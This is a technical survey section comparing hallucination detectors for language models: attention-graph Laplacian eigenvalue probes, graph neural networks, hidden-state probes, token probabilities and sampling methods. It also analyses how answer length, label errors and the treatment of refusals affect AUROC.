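*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network on the attention graph instead of choosing statistics in advance. In its detector, CHARM, each link carries its attention weights from every head and layer, and each token carries its self-attention weights and, optionally, its hidden state. In each round, the network updates each token's representation using messages from the tokens it attends to. The network then scores either single tokens or the whole answer. To save computation, CHARM can drop links whose weights all fall below a threshold.

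Frasca and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, CHARM can approximate Lookback Lens and the log-determinant score arbitrarily closely. These features come from the rows and diagonal of the attention map, but LapEigvals also needs column averages. CHARM's update passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's representation cannot record how much attention it receives from later tokens. The final pooling step could recover this information for tokens the network can recognise, such as the start marker. Frasca and colleagues also report that CHARM consistently outperformed the methods it generalises, and that the graph structure mattered in their ablations. This suggests that a flexible classifier can use information about which tokens attend to which, although CHARM can also combine attention with hidden states.

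LapEigvals also discards the order of the tokens when it sorts the eigenvalues. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, an ICML 2026 paper, treats attention as a signal and measures how rapidly it changes, using methods such as the Fourier transform. These frequencies describe variation in the attention distribution itself, whereas those in Noël's scores describe how hidden states vary across the links of a graph. Hallucinated tokens tended to have more high-frequency energy. The resulting detector outperformed earlier attention-based methods on RAGTruth and HalluRAG, two benchmarks of answers based on supplied documents.

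### A sink signal in a measure that ignores sinks

SinkProbe's results suggest that LapEigvals works because its eigenvalues contain sink scores. But Viganò and colleagues found that, of the measures they compared, the entropy of the directed Laplacian's diagonal depended least on the sink score. The subtraction of self-attention explains this more fully than the division by degree they point to, and it resolves the apparent conflict between the two findings.

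Suppose that every token after the first gives a share c of its attention to the first token. It divides the remaining 1 − c among the other available tokens, including itself, in proportions that do not depend on c. For every later token, both the attention it receives and the attention it gives itself are then proportional to 1 − c, and so is their difference. The first token's sink score is (1 + (T − 1)c)/T. Subtracting its self-attention of 1 gives

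λ₁ = −(1 − c)(T − 1)/T

This is also proportional to 1 − c. Strengthening the sink therefore multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, as in this invented four-token example:

| | Sink share c = 0.5 | Sink share c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sink scores** | 0.625, 0.333, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.133, 0.08, 0.04 |
| **Laplacian eigenvalues** | −0.375, −0.167, 0.1, 0 | −0.15, −0.067, 0.04, 0 |
| **Entropy of the sink scores** | 1.19 | 0.77 |
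| **Entropy of the eigenvalues' sizes** | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Entropy is computed after dividing each value by the total. This division cancels the eigenvalues' common factor, so their entropy stays the same as the sink grows. The sink scores have no common factor, and their entropy falls. Both steps in the Laplacian's definition are needed to keep the eigenvalue entropy constant. If D held column totals instead of averages, the first diagonal entry would be (T − 1)c, which grows with the sink.

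LapEigvals does not divide its eigenvalues by their total, so the factor 1 − c still affects the probe's input even when the start marker is not among the features. This is also consistent with the finding that LapEigvals comes close to its best score with only a few values per head.

Real heads follow this pattern only approximately, because tokens give different shares of their attention to the sink. Viganò and colleagues also compared different heads, which vary in much more than sink strength, while a detector compares the same head on different answers. A direct test would divide each head's eigenvalues by their total size before training the probe. If sink strength is the main signal, the AUROC should drop substantially.

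### Holding received attention fixed

Dahlem and colleagues tested more directly whether the signal lies in how much attention tokens receive or in which tokens attend to which. They compared each attention graph with randomised versions in which every token received the same total attention as in the original. For each statistic they computed a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real value and the average for the randomised graphs. If received attention fully determined a statistic, its z-score would no longer separate hallucinated answers from correct ones.

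The z-score of conductance, which measures bottlenecks in the query-key graph, had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. The z-score of σ₂, the second singular value of the query-key matrix, still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. The difference between the two held across quartiles of answer length.

The contrast is surprising because σ₂ and conductance are normally strongly correlated. Averaged over all the heads of Pythia-160M, they had a correlation of −0.99. Most of their shared variation apparently comes from the distribution of received attention, but σ₂ also contains a signal that is detectable only after controlling for that distribution.

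Dahlem and colleagues defend conductance's dependence on received attention as expected, arguing that concentrated attention creates a bottleneck. That may describe the graph correctly, but for detection the dependence means that conductance adds little to the column totals, which are much easier to compute. This limited benefit is consistent with SinkProbe's success using received attention alone.

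The σ₂ result is the best evidence that a detector loses information by keeping only received attention and self-attention, as LapEigvals does. It only partly supports the original conjecture. The models read supplied answers, so the signal may reflect how a model processes a wrong answer rather than how it comes to write one. Dahlem and colleagues also did not run LapEigvals. Adding each head's σ₂ to a probe that already has the sink scores would show how much the pairing of tokens improves detection.

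## Comparison with hidden states, token probabilities and repeated sampling

An attention map records how much each token draws on earlier tokens, but not what information it receives from them. That information is in the hidden states, while the token probabilities show how confident the model was in each word it wrote. Both take much less space to store than attention maps, so LapEigvals is worth the extra storage only if it outperforms them or improves detection when combined with them. In the main comparisons in their two papers, Binkowski and colleagues tested it only against other attention-based detectors. Comparisons with other signals come from later studies, some of which change the Laplacian or use answers that the tested model did not write.

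### Hidden-state probes on the same answers

The closest comparison comes from the experiments on CHARM, the graph neural network described in the previous section. Frasca and colleagues used answers from Mistral-7B-instruct on three datasets: Movies (factual recall), WinoBias (sentences where a stereotype can mislead the model about whom a pronoun refers to) and Math (arithmetic). They labelled the answers by checking them against reference answers, following Orgad and colleagues (2025). They describe their LapEigvals baseline as Binkowski and colleagues' spectral method with logistic regression, which implies that it uses the directed Laplacian.

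The test AUROCs were:

| Detector | Movies | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token probabilities** | 0.586 | 0.645 | 0.545 |
| **Log-determinants of each head, best of three layers** | 0.730 | 0.672 | 0.686 |
| **LapEigvals** | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| **Hidden-state probe, layer 24** | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| **Hidden-state probe, layer 28** | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| **Hidden-state probe, layer 32** | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.766 |

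LapEigvals did far better than token probabilities, but the hidden-state probe at layer 24 beat it by 0.025 to 0.041 on every dataset. That probe uses the 4,096 numbers in one token's hidden state as input, while LapEigvals with k = 100 would use 102,400 from this model. On WinoBias, the probes at layers 28 and 32 scored slightly below LapEigvals.

Gaps of this size can also depend on how carefully each probe was tuned. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a comparison of hidden-state detectors, a better regularisation setting raised one probe's mean AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921. Frasca and colleagues tuned their detectors on validation data, which makes a badly chosen setting less likely, but they report no error bars for LapEigvals or the hidden-state probes. Their comparison also covers only one language model.

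Dahlem and colleagues found a similar pattern for other graph statistics. In their length-controlled comparison, hidden-state detectors were best or tied for best in 7 of 11 settings, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.72. They did not test LapEigvals, so their results show that hidden states are a strong baseline but not how far LapEigvals falls behind them.

### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

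Token probabilities are the cheapest signal. If the model gave probability p_t to the t-th token of an answer with T tokens, the answer's perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

High perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to the words it generated. Mean token entropy averages the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, so it also depends on how the model spread probability over words it did not generate.

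Sampling methods generate several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, a widely used example, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of the probability in group c. If ten equally weighted answers all agree, the result is 0, and if they split seven to three, it is 0.61. Grouping by meaning treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, which perplexity cannot do.

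*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares semantic entropy with two hidden-state probes, one of them trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| **Probe that predicts semantic entropy** | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
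| **Other hidden-state probe ("PC probe")** | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| **Probability of the whole answer** | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |

Sampling was clearly best on TriviaQA. On MedicalQA, the differences between the methods are too small to rank them, given standard deviations of about 0.055.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best hidden-state probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367, and no sampling method exceeded 0.55.

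The source of the answers probably explains much of this disagreement. In the study where sampling did well, the model answered the questions itself. In the other study, the researchers ran prompts and existing answers through the model in a single pass. One of their datasets, HaluEval, supplies a right and a wrong answer to each question. Semantic entropy depends only on the question, so both answers get the same score, and its AUROC on a full set of such pairs is exactly 0.5. It could still predict very well which questions the model will get wrong.

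Token probabilities are also much less informative when the model reads text it did not write. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports mean AUROCs of 0.533 for perplexity and 0.529 for entropy on paired examples. The paper warns that several of its other baselines were designed for use during generation and that its results do not contradict their published scores.

These studies did not include LapEigvals, and its scores from elsewhere don't show how it compares with the methods they tested. In their 2026 paper, Binkowski and colleagues obtained 0.824 for LapEigvals on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, lower than the 0.884 for semantic entropy above, but the prompts, answers and labelling differed.

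### Transfer to new models and new datasets

A trained detector would be more useful if it also worked on models whose answers nobody has labelled. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues tested this with eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven benchmarks, including questions, mathematics, code and tool calls. They trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and refusals counted as correct.

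Their LapEigvals baseline differs from the original method in almost every step:

| Step | Original LapEigvals | Version in CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens** | prompt and answer | a window of answer tokens |
| **Matrix** | directed Laplacian | normalised Laplacian of the symmetrised map |
| **Eigenvalues** | largest | smallest after the trivial one |
| **Heads** | kept separate | mean and standard deviation within each layer |

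Some change to the original features was necessary because models with different numbers of heads produce feature vectors of different lengths. But this version leaves out the prompt, where the strongest attention sinks usually are, so it loses much of the received attention that SinkProbe found useful. It also measures connectivity, which the original features cannot. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well the original features work.

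The other trained baselines use hidden states. One of them, SAPLMA, trains a small neural network on the hidden state of the last answer token at a middle layer. Hidden states vary in length between models, so Deng and colleagues spread each one over a longer vector of fixed length and filled the gaps with zeros.

In a second experiment, they kept the model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The mean AUROCs for both experiments were:

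| Detector | New model family | Same model, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **Four trained baselines, including the altered LapEigvals** | 0.498–0.518 | 0.637–0.680 |
| **Perplexity** | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| **InterrogateLLM** | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| **CHORD** | 0.804 | 0.780 |

The figures for perplexity and semantic entropy are averages of the published scores. InterrogateLLM prompts the model to reconstruct the question from its answer and compares the result with the original question. These three methods involve no training, so their scores are the same in both columns.

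The hidden-state probes failed on a new model family because positions in a hidden state don't correspond across families. For example, the 17th number in a Llama hidden state has no counterpart in a Qwen hidden state, even if the vectors are padded to the same length.

The failure of the altered LapEigvals is more informative, because its features have the same definition in every model. Its mean of 0.498 was the lowest in the first column, and all 56 of its scores were between 0.470 and 0.530. If the features had reversed direction in the new family, some scores should have been well below 0.5. Apparently, nothing the detector learned from two families also held for the third.

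On a new benchmark with the same model, the altered features were better than chance but still weak. On Qwen3-14B, a detector trained on these features from thousands of labelled answers to other tasks averaged 0.636. Perplexity, which needs no labels, averaged 0.649, and SAPLMA averaged 0.681.

CHORD itself did much better, but it builds its graph from hidden states rather than attention maps. Its nodes are blocks of hidden-state values from selected layers and tokens, and it learns how strongly to link them. During training, it repeatedly holds out one source model and favours updates that also help on that model. Mean AUROC on new families fell from 0.804 to 0.708 without the learned attention over the graph, and to 0.727 without the held-out training. Both figures are close to InterrogateLLM's 0.715.

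Deng and colleagues cite LapEigvals as an inspiration and argue that relations between tokens transfer better than the hidden states themselves. To support this, they built a simple graph with links weighted by the distance between tokens' hidden states. A detector trained on the graph's features scored 0.62 to 0.67 on another model, while one trained on averages of hidden states scored 0.47 to 0.52.

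This explanation is incomplete because the graph features are themselves weighted averages of the hidden states, so they use the same model-specific coordinates as the plain averages. It is unclear why changing the weights would overcome a mismatch between the models' coordinates. The result shows that some signal transferred, but it does not establish that relations between tokens carried it, and it provides no evidence that features of attention maps transfer.

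### SAUQ and its LapEigvals variant

Token probabilities may fail when attention maps are still informative. Viganò and colleagues gave a model strings of bits to copy, some with only 0s and others with a single 1 among the 0s. The second kind is harder to copy, but as the strings grew longer, perplexity and mean token entropy became almost the same for both kinds. Scores that also used attention still distinguished them.

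One of these scores is SAUQ, the version of RAUQ from the previous section that uses the Token Difference Operator. It works as follows:

1. In each of the middle layers (10 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B), choose the head whose attention among the answer tokens has the highest participation ratio.
2. At every answer token, compute g_t, the participation ratio of that head's Token Difference Operator over the prompt and the answer so far.
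3. Start with the confidence c_1 = p_1 and update it at each later token with RAUQ's formula.
4. Average −log c_t over the answer to get one uncertainty score per layer.
5. Use the highest of these scores.

When the head delivers similar content to every token, g_t is low and less confidence carries over from earlier tokens. SAUQ takes the maximum over layers so that a collapse in one head raises the uncertainty even if the other heads look normal. No step requires labels, although the choice of middle layers and the weight of 0.2 on each token's own probability come from earlier work on RAUQ.

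The results below are again prediction rejection ratios. To compute one, suppose a user rejects the least confident answers first and records the average quality of the remaining answers after each rejection. If a is the mean of these records, the ratio is

(a_score − a_random) / (a_perfect − a_random)

where a_perfect comes from rejecting the worst answers first. For example, take two right and two wrong answers, and a score that rejects them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers among those that remain is 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. The best order gives 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so the ratio is 0.57. The AUROC of the same score is 0.75, so the two measures are on different scales.

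The mean ratios for question answering (QA) and summarisation were:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, QA | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Qwen2.5-7B, QA | Qwen2.5-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity** | 0.296 | 0.456 | 0.216 | 0.381 |
| **Mean token entropy** | 0.372 | 0.446 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
| **RAUQ** | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.332 |
| **LapEigvals variant** | 0.328 | 0.410 | not reported | not reported |
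| **SAUQ** | 0.383 | 0.507 | 0.372 | 0.358 |
| **Semantic entropy, 10 samples** | 0.312 | 0.032 | 0.259 | 0.143 |
| **Laplacian of sampled answers, 10 samples** | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.410 | 0.323 |
| **LUQ, 10 samples** | 0.392 | 0.324 | 0.440 | 0.359 |

Viganò and colleagues do not give a formula for the Laplacian signal in the LapEigvals variant, but the signal has to reduce each attention map to one number, so the variant does not test the full probe. Comparing the variant with perplexity shows that this number contributes little. If g_t were always close to zero, c_t would be about 0.2 p_t, and the score would rank answers almost exactly as perplexity does. Compared with perplexity, the Laplacian signal raised the ratio from 0.296 to 0.328 on questions but lowered it from 0.456 to 0.410 on summaries.

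For Llama, SAUQ and mean token entropy have similar average scores on questions but do well on different datasets. On TriviaQA, mean token entropy scored 0.566 and SAUQ only 0.291. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, entropy scored 0.244 and SAUQ 0.559. These differences are too large to be noise, given standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, and an average over four datasets therefore depends heavily on which datasets it includes.

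SAUQ's clearest success was on Llama's summaries, where it also beat every sampling method. But about half of its lead over RAUQ disappeared when Viganò and colleagues controlled for summary length. With Qwen, perplexity and mean token entropy beat SAUQ on summaries, and several sampling methods beat it on questions. Viganò and colleagues suggest that Qwen has weaker attention sinks, which would leave less for their operator to correct.

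The best sampling method on Llama's questions also uses Laplacian eigenvalues, but from a graph unrelated to the attention graph. Its nodes are the ten sampled answers, and the link between two answers is stronger when a second model classifies them as agreeing. Because this graph is undirected, the number of eigenvalues near zero indicates how many separate groups the answers form, and so how many different answers Llama gave.

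### Adding attention features to hidden states

Even if LapEigvals is weaker than a hidden-state probe, it could improve a detector that uses both. How much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Take the scores on Math, 0.777 for the layer-24 probe and 0.736 for LapEigvals, and assume that both follow normal distributions with equal spread in each class. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores among answers with the same label, the best linear combination would have these AUROCs:

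| Correlation ρ | AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.84 |
| **0.5** | 0.79 |
| **0.83** | 0.78 |

If the correlation is 0.83, adding LapEigvals to hidden states does not improve detection. The experiments described here do not test this combination or report the correlation, so it is unknown whether adding the eigenvalues helps.

CHARM comes closest to such a test, because it can use attention weights with or without hidden states. Frasca and colleagues also tested it on two datasets of answers and summaries that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote from supplied documents, called NQ and CNN. In those datasets, each token has its own label. AUROCs are comparable only within a row:

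| Dataset | Best hidden-state probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movies** | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| **WinoBias** | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| **Math** | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |
| **NQ, tokens** | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| **CNN, tokens** | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |

On Movies, NQ and CNN, attention alone beat the best hidden-state probe. LapEigvals's deficit on Movies therefore comes from how it summarises the attention maps, which do contain the needed information. Frasca and colleagues suggest that when a document supplies the facts, attention carries most of the signal and hidden states lead the detector to fit accidental patterns.

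Combining attention with hidden states worked best on WinoBias and Math, where adding hidden states to attention raised the AUROC by 0.074 and 0.043, respectively. The gain from adding attention to hidden states is harder to estimate from these results because CHARM uses every token and a nonlinear network, while the hidden-state probe is linear and uses one token. Part of CHARM's lead over the probe could therefore come from its more flexible classifier.

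In an ablation, Frasca and colleagues removed the links that show which tokens attend to which, so the network could use only each token's hidden state and self-attention. On Math, its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.817 for the best full version. The links made a larger difference on CNN, where they raised the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.754.

*EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for models that take images as well as text, combines the two kinds of signal differently, by training a separate classifier on each head's output and each layer's hidden state and then merging the classifiers' predictions. A head's output reflects both where the head attended and the information at those positions, and it takes far less memory than the attention map.

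### What each kind of detector needs

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) classifies training-free methods by how many passes through the model they make and what they read from it. The table below extends this classification to trained detectors. If the table lists no labels for a method, its score can rank answers without them, but choosing a threshold for warnings may still require some.

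| Detector | Labelled answers | Generations | Access | Memory and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity, mean token entropy** | none | 1 | token probabilities; entropy needs the full distribution | one number per answer token |
| **Semantic entropy and similar methods** | none | several, often 10 | text; some versions also need token probabilities | little storage, but extra generation and usually a second model to compare answers |
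| **Asking the model whether its answer is true** | none | 1, plus a second pass | token probabilities | one extra pass |
| **SAUQ** | none | 1 | token probabilities and attention maps from the middle layers | on the order of T³ operations per chosen head at every answer token |
| **Hidden-state probe** | from the same model | 1 | hidden states | about 8 KB per answer for one vector of 4,096 numbers |
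| **LapEigvals** | from the same model | 1 | attention maps from all heads and layers | grows with T² if the maps are stored; two numbers per token and head if they are not |
| **CHARM** | from the same model | 1 | attention maps, optionally with hidden states | about 104 MB per graph on NQ with attention only, after dropping weak links |
| **CHORD** | from other models | 1 | hidden states from several layers and tokens | a graph over blocks of the selected hidden states |

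## Testing for answer length, label errors and new data

Right and wrong answers often differ in length. A model may give only a name when it answers correctly but write a whole sentence when it is guessing. Any feature that varies with length can then predict errors, even if it doesn't reflect how the model used its prompt. Laplacian eigenvalues vary with length in several ways, so researchers need to rule out length as the explanation before they credit a detector's success to the attention graph. Wrong labels and the quirks of a single dataset can also distort results.

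### How length affects Laplacian features

Text length can affect the eigenvalues through the degrees, because column totals grow with the text. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token's total is 1 + ½ + … + 1/T, which is 5.19 for 100 tokens and 5.88 for 200. LapEigvals uses averages, which avoid this growth but still vary somewhat with length. In the same example, the first token's average falls from 0.052 to 0.029. In a head with a strong sink, the sink receives about the same share of attention from every position, so its average hardly changes.

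The size of the graph also affects the eigenvalues of an undirected Laplacian. Suppose that every token attends only to the one before it. The symmetrised graph is then a line with links of weight ½, and its Fiedler value is

1 − cos(π/T)

The Fiedler value is 0.00049 for 100 tokens and 0.00012 for 200. Doubling the length divides it by four, although the head does the same thing at every token.

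LapEigvals has a further dependence on length because it keeps the k largest eigenvalues, and the k-th largest of many values tends to be higher than the k-th largest of a few. If the eigenvalues were independent and evenly spread over a range, the k-th largest of T would lie, on average, a fraction 1 − k/(T + 1) of the way up that range:

| Tokens | 10th largest | 100th largest |
|---|---|---|
| **120** | 0.92 | 0.17 |
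| **150** | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| **240** | 0.96 | 0.59 |

If eigenvalues were evenly spaced, thirty extra tokens would barely change the tenth-largest but could double the hundredth-largest. Real eigenvalues are not evenly spaced, so the size of the change will differ. But a probe with k = 100 receives the hundredth-largest eigenvalue from every head, and it could probably estimate the length of the text quite well by combining a thousand of these values. Using eigenvalues at fixed fractions of the ranking, such as 10% and 20% of the way down, would largely remove this effect.

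T includes the prompt as well as the answer. When the prompt contains a fixed set of solved examples, T varies with the lengths of the question and the answer, and either length could be related to errors.

### How well length alone predicts errors

Dahlem and colleagues measured the length of 900 supplied answers, 300 from each of three benchmarks. As a predictor of hallucination, length alone was weak on TruthfulQA (an AUROC of 0.56), better on MedHallu (0.74) and nearly perfect on HaluEval (0.96). On HaluEval, the conductance of Pythia-160M's attention graphs had a raw AUROC of 0.97, hardly better than counting tokens.

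Dividing a feature by a power of the length does not reliably remove its correlation with length. On GPT-2, a spectral feature called λ₂ had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing it by the square root of the number of tokens changed the correlation to −0.61.

For answers that a model writes itself, *The Illusion of Progress* provides length baselines. Five of its six authors also wrote the LapEigvals paper, and the two studies overlap in their set-up: Llama-3.1-8B, five solved examples in the prompt, a temperature of 0.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table puts its AUROCs beside those of LapEigvals:

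| Dataset | Answer length | Mean length of 10 samples | Standard deviation of 10 lengths | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NQ-Open** | 0.686 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.793 |
| **SQuAD** | 0.687 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.782 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.640 | 0.716 | 0.806 | 0.872 |

LapEigvals scores 0.10 to 0.23 higher than a baseline that uses only answer length, so length alone is unlikely to explain its results. This gap is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different subsets of questions and treated refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, which probably helped the length baseline, since a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is longer than an answer that is just a name. However, LapEigvals can also reflect the length of the question, and a probe can combine length with other weak signals.

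The last length baseline is in effect a sampling method, since answers that disagree tend to differ in length. It requires ten generations per question but no access to the model's internals.

Answer length can be a legitimate warning sign if wrong answers are longer. But measuring length takes almost no computation, so a detector that needs every attention map has to predict errors better than length alone.

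### Length-controlled AUROC

Suppose 10 of 100 short answers and 90 of 100 long answers are wrong, and a score is 0 for every short answer and 1 for every long one. If we draw one wrong and one correct answer at random, the wrong one is long and the correct one short in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. In another 18%, the two have the same score, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But within either length group, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

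Suppose a second score ignores length and has an AUROC of 0.70 within each group. Its AUROC on all 200 answers is also 0.70. The score that measures only length has a higher AUROC on the pooled answers, but the second score has a higher one within each group because it carries a signal other than length.

Length-controlled AUROC turns this comparison into a procedure. Dahlem and colleagues calculate it as follows:

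1. Sort the answers by their length in tokens, leaving out the prompt, and divide them into B bins of equal size.
2. Use the smallest B for which every bin contains at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, and the rank correlation between score and length within each bin is below 0.10 in size.
3. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and subtract the prediction from the score.
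4. Compute the AUROC of what remains in each bin, and average the bins by their number of pairs.

The formula is

AUROC_LC = Σ_b w_b AUROC_b, where w_b = n₁b n₀b / Σ_c n₁c n₀c

and n₁b and n₀b are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in bin b. In the example, each group has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, so the two groups have equal weight. The length score gets 0.50 and the other score 0.70.

The procedure works poorly when nearly all short answers have one label and nearly all long answers have the other. In the example, only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer fall within the same length group. If 1 short answer and 99 long ones were wrong, only 198 pairs would be left. HaluEval is close to this extreme. When its data is sorted by length and split into quarters, the share of hallucinations ranges from a few per cent in one quarter to about 99% in another. Most of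 the usable evidence comes from answers of medium length, and Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that their HaluEval results are the most confounded of the three.

The minimum of 25 pairs is also a weak requirement, since one hallucinated and 25 correct answers would meet it. In such a bin, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of 0.3. Weighting by pairs reduces the effect of these bins on the result, but a study should still report how many pairs each bin contains.

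### Signals that remain after length control

Controlling for answer length lowered the raw AUROCs by up to 0.28. The drop was 0.13 for conductance with Pythia-160M on HaluEval. AUROC fell by about 0.09 for hidden-state features and barely changed for the entropy of the model's output.

Dahlem and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on three summaries of each answer's attention graphs: the means of the highest and lowest quarters of the conductances, and the standard deviation of σ₂, the second singular value of the query-key matrix. Its length-controlled AUROCs were:

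| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | 0.750 | 0.594 | 0.588 |
| **Pythia-160M** | 0.828 | 0.543 | 0.530 |
| **BERT** | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.566 |
| **Flan-T5, cross-attention** | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| **Flan-T5, decoder** | 0.768 | 0.550 | 0.546 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.721 | 0.609 | 0.547 |

Some signal clearly remains on HaluEval, where the average is 0.72, compared with 0.56 and 0.58 on the other two benchmarks. However, HaluEval is also the benchmark where length is hardest to control.

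The weakest scores may be close to chance. Dahlem and colleagues normally report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a useless score would average about 0.52 on the 618 MedHallu answers, or more after length control reduces the number of pairs. Their summary gives a range of 0.62 to 0.84 for the signal that survives, which leaves out most of the TruthfulQA and MedHallu results.

Adding the spread of the asymmetry coefficient G clearly improved this probe in 5 of 15 combinations without Llama, but the average gain was only 0.012. On HaluEval with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.721 to 0.745. In a decoder, G depends only on self-attention, so the Llama result suggests that self-attention adds a little information beyond conductance and σ₂ for answers of a given length.

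Another way to control for length is to compare each graph with random graphs of the same size. Dahlem and colleagues generated 50 random graphs for every attention graph, matching the entropy of its attention, and expressed each statistic as a z-score relative to them. On HaluEval with Pythia-160M, the z-score of conductance had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly below the 0.97 for raw conductance. They conclude that the signal is not an artefact of graph size.

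That conclusion is too strong, because a z-score can depend on length too. Its denominator is the standard deviation across the random graphs, and the paper reports that the variance of the conductance estimate tends to fall as answers get longer. The same deviation from the random average then produces a larger z-score for a longer answer, so the z-scores also need length control.

Dahlem and colleagues did not run this test on LapEigvals because, they explain, a fair comparison would require its full training procedure. A length-controlled test of LapEigvals should also match answers on total token count, since its eigenvalues are computed from both the prompt and the answer.

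### Errors in the labels

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish between label errors that are unrelated to a detector's score and errors that depend on something the score also measures. Errors of the unrelated kind pull every detector towards 0.5. Let a be the share of correct answers among those labelled as hallucinations, and b the share of hallucinations among those labelled as correct. Then

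measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Good detectors score lower than they should, but their ranking stays the same.

Label errors that depend on answer length can change the ranking of detectors. Suppose that half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long answers are wrong, so length does not predict correctness. If the labelling rule also marks 20 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong, 50 short answers and 70 long ones are labelled wrong. The AUROC of length rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and any detector that measures length gains an advantage. Controlling for length would remove this advantage, because length still does not predict the labels within each group.

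Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores under seven labelling rules, with four models and four datasets. When the rule used word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores. When a judge model supplied the labels, length ranked last. On 450 answers labelled by human annotators, judge models and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, agreed most closely with the human labels.

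ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap, penalises long answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral-7B's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual threshold of 0.3, whether or not they were right. The researchers exploited this effect to raise a detector's AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times.

In that paper, ROUGE and the judge both caught 95.7% of the hallucinations that people identified, but only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE flagged were real hallucinations, compared with 73.6% for the judge. These figures contradict a passage in the paper that describes ROUGE as precise but prone to miss hallucinations. ROUGE's many false alarms are consistent with it rejecting correct answers for being long.

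Judge labels do not always remove the advantage of length. Under the same judge, the length of Mistral's answers had a mean AUROC of 0.693, higher than perplexity at 0.635. Either Mistral's wrong answers really are longer, or the judge's labels have some of the same bias. Only human labels on answers of different lengths could distinguish between these explanations.

The same judge produced the labels for LapEigvals. If people would overturn about a quarter of its hallucination labels there, as they did on this deliberately difficult sample, and the errors were unrelated to the probe's score, they would noticeably lower the measured AUROC. But the errors may be related to the score, because a trained probe can learn the judge's mistakes, and repeating them raises the measured AUROC when the same judge labels the test answers.

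For most question-answering datasets, Khazem labels responses by checking whether they contain the text of a reference answer. This favours long responses, which have more chances to contain it. Santilli and colleagues warn that a similar rule rewards models for listing several answers at once. Some of the Free-Energy Signatures also measure length, so the labels and the features could share a length bias.

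### Refusals and unequal classes

The treatment of refusals can change a detector's score more than most changes to the detector. Take 100 hallucinated answers, 100 correct answers and 50 refusals, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on the first two groups. Suppose that it gives all refusals its lowest scores:

| Rule for refusals | Example of a study that uses it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Discard them** | LapEigvals | 0.80 |
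| **Count them as correct** | CHORD | 0.87 |
| **Count them as hallucinations** | *The Illusion of Progress* | 0.53 |

Discarding refusals gives the clearest test of whether a detector distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. But a deployed detector will encounter refusals, and a study that discards them does not show how the detector will handle them.

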